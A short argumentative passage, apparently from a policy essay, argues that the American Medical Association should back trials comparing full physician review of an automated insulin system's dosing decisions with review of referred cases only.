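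The June policy, taken literally, would count against the teacher's insulin pump, even though good trials support the pump. The October standard fits the pump better because it makes authority depend on results. But if authority has to rest on evidence, oversight should too. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in remaining necessary, so it should support trials in which some patients' doctors review every decision a machine makes and others review only the cases it refers to them. If patients in the second group did as well or better, doctors would need some other reason to insist on approving every dose.
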